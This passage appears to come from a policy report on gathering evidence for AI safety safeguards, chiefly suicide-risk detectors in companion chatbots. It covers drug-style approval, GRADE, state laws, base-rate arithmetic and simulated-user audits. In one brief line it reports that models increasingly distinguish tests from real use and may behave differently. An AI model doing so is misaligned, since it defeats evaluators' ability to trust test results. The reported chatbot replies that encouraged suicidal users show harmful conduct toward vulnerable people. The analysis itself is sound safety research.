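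Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares that plan to "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have specified protections in place once its model shows a specified dangerous capability. If the capability never appears, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing. People who disagree about the future can therefore agree on a rule, but the developer still needs a safeguard that works if the capability does appear. Transformer gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The company might be allowed to release it only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice. Someone still has to decide which tests would show this before release.

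The two sides agree more about gathering evidence than about restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, accepts prediction and analysis grounded in technical methods and historical experience as evidence, in addition to observed harm.

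The remaining dispute is over who has to produce the evidence and what happens if nobody does. If a legislature must prove that a detector works before requiring it, a lack of evidence leaves the chatbot on the market without one, whereas the chatbot stays off the market if the company must supply that proof before release. Both rules are "evidence-based," so choosing between them means deciding whether users should bear the risk of an unproven product or the company should bear the delay, which more data about detectors would not settle.

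### Borrowing the model used for drugs

Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Several people have proposed a similar system for AI, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, who recommended it to Congress. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

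The FDA's method, called approval regulation, combines two powers. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Governments can use either power alone. For example, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, made AI developers report certain test results without giving anyone a veto. The two powers reinforce each other. Companies run the tests the regulator wants because approval depends on them, and they usually test more than they would have chosen to. A drug company also has reason to behave well because much of its future profit depends on other drugs it will bring to the regulator. Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments that precede the regulator's decision.

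This works for drugs because the regulator knows what it is approving. A molecule stays the same after approval, so results from thousands of patients all apply to the same drug. Developers and users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it isn't clear how much they can change before the model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The company that deploys a model also may not have built it, and may lack the information to test it properly.

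Drug regulators also know roughly where to look for trouble. Many medicines strain the liver, and researchers have long had ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Nobody can list all the serious harms of frontier AI in advance, or credibly estimate the probability of some that are on the list. Developers look for harms by red-teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave, but testers tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

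Enforcement is also harder for AI than for drugs. A drug trial is difficult to hide because it needs hospitals and patients, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and may not document the results. The developer could also train a model without telling the regulator, or in a country with weaker rules. A veto on release may come too late if someone steals the model during development. Carpenter and Ezell see some grounds for optimism, since training a frontier model takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small.

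Carpenter and Ezell regard these as obstacles that regulators might overcome, and the history of American drug regulation gives some support for this view. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them beforehand. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as science and regulation developed together. AI regulation could grow in the same way, starting with reporting duties and adding vetoes later. But Carpenter and Ezell see a serious problem with this gradual path, because the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned enough, and might be hard to recover from.

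The drug model suits the detector better than it suits frontier AI. The detector is a specific program run by a known company, and the harm it should prevent is clear. A regulator could set the tests and refuse approval if the detector failed them, although it would have to judge by detections or calls rather than deaths. Nearly all of Carpenter and Ezell's objections still apply to a safeguard meant to make a frontier model safe enough to release, because the regulator can't approve the safeguard without also judging what the model could do if it failed.

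## Grading weak evidence, and laws that require "evidence-based" safeguards

A drug regulator can refuse a medicine until its maker has run trials, but doctors, surgeons and teachers often have to decide about methods that nobody has tested on a large scale. Their fields have developed frameworks for these decisions, called evidence-based practice, which allow some use of unproven methods despite the name. American legislators have now put "evidence-based" into laws on suicide detection in chatbots, mostly without specifying how much evidence they require.

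### Rating the evidence apart from the advice

The World Health Organization and many other medical bodies write their guidelines using a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel of experts first rates its *certainty* that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate, as high, moderate, low or very low. It then decides separately whether to recommend the treatment, and how strongly.

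Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high certainty, while other comparisons usually start at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are badly run, contradict one another, contain too few events, or concern different people or outcomes from the ones it cares about. It also lowers the rating if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if the effect grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

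The digital safety plan in Anthropic's banner shows how this works. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley et al., 2018) studied 1,640 American patients. Some of them wrote a safety plan with hospital staff and then received follow-up phone calls. Over six months, about 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of patients who received usual care at other hospitals. Patients were not randomly assigned to the plan, so the evidence starts at low certainty. Although the study was large and its results encouraging, a panel judging the chatbot would lower the rating to very low, because a banner on a screen is very different from a conversation with hospital staff followed by phone calls.

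The panel also considers the size of the benefits and harms, the cost, and what the people affected would want, so a very low rating doesn't determine the recommendation by itself. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed people would choose the treatment, and that governments can usually adopt it as policy. A weak, or conditional, recommendation means that many people would reasonably decline the treatment, and that policymakers should debate it before imposing it on everyone. A law that makes every operator run a detector treats the detector as if it had a strong recommendation.

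Strong recommendations normally need good evidence, but Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines 15*, describe five situations that can justify one on weak evidence:

- The patient's life is in danger and the treatment may help, as when someone on a blood thinner is bleeding into the brain and doctors can reverse the drug.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is certain, which supports a strong recommendation against the treatment.
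- Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two treatments certainly work equally well, and one may be more dangerous.
- The treatment might cause a catastrophe, which again supports a strong recommendation against it.

Only the danger to life could support a strong recommendation for the detector, and it applies only partly, because some people who see the banner are in mortal danger but about seven in eight in the earlier example were not at risk at all. A panel would probably make a conditional recommendation for the banner, since it may save lives and does little harm. It would be much more reluctant to recommend a detector that calls the police. If a company wanted to release a dangerous chatbot because it had a detector, the possibility of catastrophe would count in favour of a strong recommendation to refuse.

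Panels often ignore these limits. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these probably fit one of the five situations. But a panel that believes in a treatment may also make a strong recommendation because it fears doctors will ignore a weak one. A legislator who wants to protect children has even more reason to avoid sounding unsure.

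GRADE panels can also recommend a treatment "only in research" when the evidence is too weak to support general use, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research is worth its cost. The police version of the detector fits these conditions well. An operator could test it on consenting adults, with a comparison group and a clinician reviewing each alert, but could not switch it on for everyone. The same restriction would be hard to justify for the banner, because it would deny users outside the study something cheap and probably harmless.

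### When the safeguard changes as people use it

GRADE works best when the treatment is settled. A new operation is more like software, because surgeons keep changing it while they learn to perform it. The health economist Martin Buxton joked that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until, suddenly, it is too late. An early trial of an operation tests a version that surgeons will soon abandon, but by the time the operation has settled, many surgeons are convinced that it works and refuse to assign patients to it at random.

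*No surgical innovation without evaluation* (McCulloch et al., 2009) proposed a sequence of stages called IDEAL to deal with this. In the *idea* stage, a surgeon tries the operation on one or a few patients and reports what happened, including failures. During *development*, a small number of surgeons refine it on perhaps a few dozen patients and record every change. In *exploration*, more hospitals join, and surgeons agree on what the operation is, whom it suits and how to measure success. In *assessment*, they compare it with current treatment, preferably in a randomised trial. In *long-term study*, they follow patients, often through a register, to find rare or late harms.

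Under IDEAL, an operator with a new detector could switch it on for a small group of volunteers and revise the banner's wording each week, as long as it recorded every revision. It would need a comparison before making the detector routine. An important advantage for the detector is that the operator can quickly rewrite a sentence users dislike. If it tested its first draft in a large trial, it might take a year to discover the problem.

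But the early stages used in surgery involve too few people to test a safeguard on ordinary chatbot users. Every patient in a surgeon's first series has the disease, whereas a few dozen chatbot users would probably include nobody with suicidal thoughts. At the prevalence OpenAI reports, the operator would need about 20,000 weekly users to include 30 people at risk in a given week. It could instead recruit people through mental health clinics, with clinicians on hand, but these people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know someone is watching.

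### Definitions with a place for unproven methods

Schools face similar pressure to use new methods before anyone has tested them. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the American education law of 2015, tells schools to use "evidence-based" methods for several purposes and, unusually, defines the term in four tiers:

| Tier | What it takes to qualify |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-run experiment with a statistically significant benefit |
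| Moderate | At least one well-run quasi-experiment, which compares groups that chance did not create, with such a benefit |
| Promising | At least one well-run correlational study with such a benefit, adjusted for differences between the groups |
| Demonstrates a rationale | Good research or a positive evaluation suggesting that the method is likely to help, plus continuing efforts to examine its effects |

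The lowest tier is meant for untested ideas. An operator could qualify a detector for this tier by citing research on crisis services, explaining how a banner might lead someone to call and how the call might lead them to safety, and continuing to study the results. A school that introduces a plausible method but never checks the results does not meet the tier's definition and, by analogy, neither would an operator that switches on a detector and does nothing more.

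The law also requires more evidence for some purposes than for others. Schools that receive certain federal school-improvement funds must spend them on methods from the top three tiers. A legislature could treat safeguards the same way, accepting a rationale for a banner on an existing product but requiring an experiment before allowing a detector to alert the police.

However, the upper tiers are easier to reach than they sound. The benefit can be in student outcomes or "other relevant outcomes", so an equivalent rule for chatbots might let an operator count clicks on the helpline number. One successful trial measuring clicks would then put the detector in the top tier, although nobody would know whether it prevented any deaths. Running more trials also raises the chance of qualifying. At the usual 5% threshold, an operator that ran 20 independent trials of a useless detector would have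 a 64% chance of at least one significant result, and about half of these false positives would favour the detector.

The promising tier has a different weakness. People who see the banner are much more likely to be suicidal than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would make even an excellent detector appear to cause suicides. The operator could adjust for how distressed each user seemed, but that adjustment would rely on the same conversations that the detector had trouble classifying.

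Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what to use. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, first published in 2018 and revised in 2022, sorts products into three tiers by purpose. Tier A products only save money or staff time, tier B products inform people about health or help them stay well, and tier C products diagnose, treat or guide care. Tier C products need the most evidence of benefit.

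A page of helpline numbers would be in tier B. The detector probably belongs in tier C, because it looks for signs of a condition in a particular person and acts on what it finds. In that tier, its operator would have to show that it works better than existing care, provide evidence that the benefits appear in practice, and agree with the buyer on how to track its performance. NICE also asks for special protections when users are vulnerable. It has a separate route, early value assessment, for promising products that can't yet meet these requirements.

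NICE wrote its standards for products that the health service considers adopting, so they would not normally cover a companion chatbot that people download themselves. Still, classifying by purpose has an advantage over the single word "evidence-based", because it separates the helpline number, which needs little testing, from the decision about whom to show it to.

### "Evidence-based" without a definition

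California's SB 243 puts its requirement in a single sentence. The California Legislature ordered operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", meaning thoughts of suicide, and defined neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Other states have borrowed the phrase or softened it:

| State | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California | "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Not stated, though the sentence appears in the section on annual reports |
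| Colorado | "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm" | Preparing the annual report |
| Oregon | "evidence-based methods for detecting input" | Detecting suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent |
| Washington | "reasonable methods for identifying expressions" | Detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders |
| New York | "reasonable efforts" | Detecting and addressing self-harm |
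| Connecticut | "clinical best practices and expertise" | Responding to users who express suicidal thoughts |

The Colorado wording comes from the version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) that the state's House amended in April. The Washington wording comes from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The evidence these laws require is mostly about detecting suicidal thoughts. Under Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), an operator must use evidence-based methods to detect users at risk, and must draw on clinical best practices to decide what to do if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The bill requires no evidence for the referral itself, even though that is the step meant to keep the user safe. An operator could therefore comply by detecting every user at risk and showing them a referral banner that they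 all ignore.

Users harmed by a violation can sue in California and Oregon for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court may have to decide what "evidence-based" means after someone has been hurt. An operator that expects such lawsuits has good reason to make its detector more sensitive, since missing a user at risk is more likely to lead to a claim than showing an unnecessary banner. The Future of Privacy Forum says it knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings (Hanson, *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*). If "evidence-based" required such a method, no operator could comply and California and Oregon would in effect have banned companion chatbots, so their legislators presumably meant something less demanding.

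In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed defining an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. A reliable method gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the method identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly does not flag. The draft's four examples all come from clinical practice. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state adopted final rules in November, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay or prevent enforcement of the legislation.

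The draft definition is an improvement, because an operator can measure all four properties and a regulator can check the figures. But it sets no minimum for any of them, so a method that researchers had tested thoroughly and found poor might still qualify. The examples also point operators towards tools that clinicians designed for a different task.

### Questionnaires and free conversation

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is an interview about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. Posner and colleagues tested it on adolescents who had attempted suicide, adolescents in a depression treatment trial, and adults in psychiatric emergency care (*The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, 2011). The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions are a few yes-or-no questions for hospital patients. Horowitz and colleagues developed them with 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in children's emergency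 departments, and checked the answers against a longer questionnaire (*Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, 2012).

Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has thought about being better off dead or about self-harm. Simon and colleagues (2013), in *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?*, followed more than 84,000 outpatients. About 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all". The draft's last example, SAFE-T, is a five-step guide that helps a clinician weigh risks and decide what to do. Its result depends on the clinician's judgement, so it has no single sensitivity or specificity that would carry over to a chatbot.

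The evidence for these tools concerns answers to particular questions. A nurse asks every patient the same question, so a "no" is informative. Chatbot users haven't been asked, so never mentioning suicide doesn't count as a "no". Users who do mention it may be writing a story, quoting a song, worrying about a friend or describing how they felt ten years ago. A detector has to work out which, a problem that a direct question mostly avoids.

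Indirect remarks are particularly difficult. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as philosophy and offered no crisis resources, whereas a clinician could have asked a follow-up question.

Even if a questionnaire's accuracy did carry over to ordinary users, most of its alarms would be false because few users are at risk. Horowitz and colleagues found that their questions identified 96.9% of patients at risk and correctly cleared 87.6% of the others. This is very useful in an emergency department, where many patients are at risk and a nurse can follow up each positive answer. Among a million chatbot users with 1,500 at risk, a detector with the same accuracy would find about 1,450 of them and wrongly flag about 124,000 other people, so only about one alarm in 86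 would be right.

An operator could still use these tools. The chatbot could ask the Columbia questions of users the detector has flagged, which is closer to what researchers tested, although people may answer a machine differently from a nurse. Or the operator could invite a sample of flagged and unflagged users to complete a questionnaire, and compare their answers with the detector's results. This would help test the detector, whose reading of free conversation is not covered by the questionnaire's existing evidence.

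### What the annual reports can show

Operators have to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but the reports that California will collect from July 2027 will include only the number of referrals and the operator's protocols, not the measurements. An operator that had run an excellent trial of its detector would have to publish the results somewhere else. Oregon also requires a yearly public report with the number of referrals, and Washington requires operators to publish that number online.

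The number of referrals, R, is the product of three others:

R = N × f × b

Here N is the number of users, f is the share of them who receive at least one referral, and b is the average number of referrals each recipient gets. Suppose one operator has a million users and shows one banner to 1% of them, while another has 100,000 users and shows five banners each to 2% of them. Both report 10,000 referrals, although the first reached 10,000 people and the second only 2,000. If the first operator's user base doubles and nothing else changes, its count also doubles, and a reader could mistake the increase for a mental health emergency or for greater diligence by the company.

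None of the three factors shows whether anyone is safer. The reports contain no rate of deaths or other harm, with or without the detector, and they leave out the people it missed. The count of referrals doesn't measure how well the detector works. It can be accurate even if the detector misses half the people at risk, although Hanson worries that missed cases will make the reports inaccurate. Comparing states won't help much either, since Washington's figures may include referrals for eating disorders that California's leave out.

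The reports will show that an operator has a protocol and uses it, and a referral count near zero from a large service would deserve an investigation. The Colorado bill, as the House amended it in April, went further by letting the attorney general require extra measurements of how well safeguards work. A state with that power could ask for the number of different people referred, the share who opened the crisis service's page, and the share of at-risk conversations that the detector missed in a sample checked by clinicians. These figures would reveal a bad detector much sooner than a referral count would, but they still wouldn't show that a good one saves lives, because they wouldn't include a comparison with users who didn't have it.

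California has since added stricter rules for children without changing what the reports contain. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a law, signed by Newsom in September 2026, that requires operators that admit children to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only one amendment to SB 243, which does not affect the section that covers the reports and contains the "evidence-based" sentence.

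Adam's Law requires some new evidence. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, by January 2028 operators must test with children and parents whether the safety features are easy to find, understand and use. They must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years when they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. Investigators could use those records to find what a detector missed. Independent audits, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes legislators had dropped from SB 243, begin in 2029. But CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) says auditors check whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, so an operator can pass even if its protocol doesn't help anyone.

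### The parachute argument

Supporters of these laws might find all this beside the point, because showing a suicidal person a crisis line number seems so obviously right that waiting for a trial looks absurd. Doctors' standard joke about this is *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, for which Smith and Pell (2003) searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that anyone who insists on a trial for everything should volunteer for one in which they might have to jump without a parachute.

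GRADE lets panels raise their certainty when an effect is very large, as it is with parachutes. Nearly everyone who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, and nearly everyone with a working one survives. Death follows the fall within minutes, and nothing else is likely to explain the difference, so a few jumps are enough to show that parachutes work.

Few medical treatments are like parachutes, whose benefit is obvious without a trial. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes et al., 2018) reviewed 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell, and found 35 that compared a medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had started randomised trials of 22 of these practices, but only six showed a clear benefit. The others had mixed results or no significant benefit, or their trials had stopped early or were still running.

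The review shows that experts who are confident enough to compare a practice to a parachute are often wrong, or at least unable to prove that they are right. The figures don't mean that about three-quarters of obvious ideas fail. Doctors usually make the parachute comparison when somebody has questioned a practice, so the sample leaves out treatments that nobody would doubt. A trial that finds no significant benefit may also have been too small to detect one.

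Kind and sensible help for people in distress has failed before. Counsellors used to offer victims of accidents and disasters a session of psychological debriefing, in which victims talked through what had happened soon after the event. *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson et al., 1997) found that 26% of debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not debriefed. The debriefed patients initially had more severe burns, which may explain some of the difference, but later reviews of several trials found no evidence that a single session prevents the disorder.

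The detector's benefit would be much less obvious than a parachute's. Most people with suicidal thoughts survive without the detector, and many who see its banner will ignore it. If the earlier guesses are right, it would reduce suicide deaths by about 4.5%, which is far too little to notice after a few uses.

Some of the operator's duties have goals that need no trial to justify them. A chatbot clearly shouldn't encourage a user to commit suicide, and a trial that let it do so would be deeply unethical. But before relying on a particular filter, the operator should test whether it prevents such encouragement over several hours of conversation.

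The operator can justify switching on the banner without a trial because the banner is cheap, easy to remove and unlikely to do much harm. Calling it a parachute implies that it obviously works, which the evidence doesn't support. That belief can do harm, because an operator that holds it will give the banner to every user at once, see no reason to keep a comparison group, and never find out if the banner doesn't work.

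## Gathering evidence without releasing the safeguard

An operator can learn a great deal about its detector before any user sees a banner. It can work out on paper what the detector could achieve, look at similar products, test the detector on written and simulated conversations, and finally run it on live ones without showing banners. These methods become more realistic in roughly that order, but also slower and more intrusive.

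### Arguments and comparisons

The easiest evidence to gather is an argument about how the safeguard would work. The operator lists each step between a suicidal thought and a prevented death, and assigns each one a number, either from research or by guessing. The earlier estimate that the detector would cut suicide deaths by 4.5% came from this method. Even a detector that missed nobody would raise the reduction only to 5%, while a banner that saved twice as many of the people it reaches would raise it to 9%, so the operator should probably work on the banner first.

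An argument that a safeguard could help misleads when it leaves out a way for the safeguard to do harm. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the language model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated. This is contrary to clinical best practice, and they warn that users may feel abandoned and stop looking for help. A developer who expects a chatbot to be safer if it backs off when a user seems suicidal could miss this harm.

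Arguments on paper are also little use for predicting how accurate the detector will be. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover what a large neural network does by testing it, since they can't trace its behaviour to a design.

Similar products can provide a first estimate. Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, has nearly the same safeguard, a classifier that reads users' messages and brings up a banner with crisis resources. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real Ash conversations from September and December 2025. Another AI model picked out conversations that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read those that the classifier had not flagged and confirmed 80 missed cases. The classifier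 had flagged 456 of the selected conversations, so even if all 456 were genuine, it caught about 85% of the cases the audit found.

That is close to the 90% assumed for the detector. But companion chatbot users may write differently from people who choose a mental health app, and the audit covered only users who agreed to share their data for research. A favourable comparison also depends on how good the other product is. Lee and colleagues note that developers often judge AI systems against existing ones that nobody formally certified.

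### How often an alert would be right

For a more direct estimate, the operator can run its detector on a test set of conversations that clinicians have already labelled. The resulting sensitivity and specificity estimate how often the detector agrees with clinicians on conversations like those in the set. To predict what will happen after release, the operator also needs to know what share of its users are at risk.

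The earlier example used 0.15% for that share, 90% for sensitivity and 99% for specificity. The sensitivity and specificity are assumptions and don't describe any real product. The 0.15% comes from an October 2025 OpenAI post and covers only users who are explicit about planning or intent in a given week, so it leaves out users at risk who only hint at such thoughts or never mention them. OpenAI also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figure significantly.

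If *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

share of alerts that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

With the assumed figures this gives about 12%, the one alert in eight found earlier. The table shows what happens among a million users when one number changes at a time:

| Users at risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
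|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 100% | 99% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Catching every user at risk hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct, because the false alerts come from the other 99.85% of users. Raising specificity to 99.9% removes nine in ten of those false alerts, so most of the remaining alerts are correct.

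Showing that a detector is this specific takes a large test set. If it raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations, the rule of three implies only that its false alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, about 31% of alerts would be correct. The operator would need about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to support a specificity of 99.9%.

The table assumes that 99% specificity means 99% of users who are not at risk get no alert in a given week. If the 99% applies to each conversation instead, a user who is not at risk and has ten conversations a week has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. About 95,000 people in a million would then see an unnecessary banner each week.

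The Ash audit gives real figures to compare with these assumptions, though for the judge rather than the classifier behind the banner. Clinicians who could not see the AI's verdicts labelled 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2% and 54.5% of its alerts were correct. That share was much higher than the imaginary detector's mainly because cases were more common, at 1% of conversations. With the same accuracy and 0.15% at risk, only about 15% of the judge's alerts would be correct. Its sensitivity is also uncertain, because catching six out of six cases is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

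Test sets mislead when their cases are unlike those in real use. Positive cases may be more or less common in the test set. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital model whose test set, drawn from past records, had 20.3% positive cases. When the researchers ran a preliminary version of the model on new patients, only 10.1% of cases were positive. Test cases may also be harder or easier than those in real use. OpenAI tests on conversations that are likely to go wrong, and says that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A set of obvious cases would instead make error rates look too low. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier research, finds that chatbots agree reasonably well with clinicians about very low and very high risk but do badly in between.

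### Experts and simulated users

Red-teaming by clinicians and security specialists shows specific ways the safeguard can fail, which the operator can then fix. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the testers may only have run out of time or ideas. Experts would be unlikely to think of testing the private code that one Ash user had for self-harm. The classifier missed it when the user later relied on the code alone, though the chatbot itself recognized the code and offered crisis resources.

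Experts also can't hold thousands of long conversations. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most studies of how chatbots respond to suicidal users grade only the reply to a single scripted message. To test whole conversations cheaply, researchers have one AI model play the user while another grades the transcript.

The largest recent study of this kind, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It used six characters, including a teenage girl and an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. The characters held 960 conversations of 20 turns with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika and four general-purpose chatbots. An AI judge then marked harmful behaviour in each reply, such as encouraging the user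 or taking the place of professional care.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five marks for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still did about as badly as the companion apps. A detector on Grok would often have flagged a risk that Grok had already recognised, though it could still have shown the user a helpline. A detector could help more with the Character.AI characters, which fully recognised the risk in at least 62% of conversations when the user had suicidal thoughts, but in at most 28% when the user had a plan.

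*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Only 1.5% of their ratings faulted the chatbot for failing to notice the risk, but 53% faulted it for never asking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and 15% for not giving a valid 24-hour crisis service. A banner would supply the missing crisis service, but it wouldn't make the chatbot ask about suicidal thoughts or current safety.

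Simulated conversations support claims about how the chatbot behaves if the judge and the simulated users are good enough. Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, checked both. Their AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.77), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the four AI models tested as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviours that the clinicians considered seriously harmful.

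The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians typically rated the realism of their communication 3 out of 5, and some said the simulated users repeated themselves. The researchers had also instructed each simulated user how openly to discuss suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of that openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness for testing a detector, because the people who say least are the hardest to detect.

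Liao and colleagues asked six outside experts whether they agreed with the definitions of harmful behaviour, and they mostly did. That doesn't show that the judge applied the definitions correctly, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the gap between the companion apps and the best general-purpose chatbots is probably too large to be entirely due to the judge's errors. Any test of a chatbot's own replies is also limited because, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when they do.

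### With and without the safeguard

The operator should run each of these tests twice, once on the chatbot alone and once with the detector added. Otherwise it may credit the detector with referrals the chatbot would have made anyway. In the Ash audit, the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed. To judge what the classifier added, one would need to know how many times its banner appeared when the chatbot had offered nothing.

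A detector can add more to a chatbot that makes few crisis referrals. Liao and colleagues report crisis-referral coverage of 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots and 5.4% for the companion apps. Suppose these are the shares of at-risk users who already get a referral, and that a detector with 90% sensitivity makes its mistakes independently of the chatbot. Adding the detector to a general-purpose chatbot would raise the share to 1 − 0.171 × 0.1, or about 98%, a gain of 15 percentage points. On a companion app, the share would rise to about 91%, a gain of 85 points. The independence assumption is optimistic, because the detector may well miss the same veiled remarks as the chatbot. If the general-purpose chatbot also missed everyone the detector missed, the gain would be only 7 points.

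The nearest thing to a large test of this kind is *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), which compares consumer apps with direct access to the models behind them through an API. Outside developers use the API to build their own products, and it can lack the apps' extra protections. Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each by both routes, and counted how often the models answered directly. Clinicians had already rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. For the riskiest questions, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% in the apps. For the next-riskiest group, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

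The apps' extra layers seem to help a lot, but not in every case. Over all 30 questions, Gemini answered slightly more often in its app than through the API, and ChatGPT answered one of the riskiest questions 25% of the time in its app but 1% of the time through the API. The study can't show which safeguards caused these differences, because some companies don't disclose what their apps add. A direct answer isn't always harmful, since someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts should get one. The study also used only single questions in English. Still, an operator that builds a companion on one of these models can't assume its users will get the protection researchers measured in the consumer app.

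Testing a dangerous system without its safeguard matters most when the company is relying on that safeguard to justify release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. The compliance test alone would have put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored only 45% for knowledge and so could do less damage if its safeguards failed.

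### Replaying past conversations

The operator can run the detector on real conversations that ended badly instead of invented ones. OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when it replayed incidents involving an AI agent with new safeguards in place. The replay shows which incidents the detector would have flagged and how early. An alert three weeks before a death is far more useful than one in the last message, and few other tests before release measure how early an alert would come.

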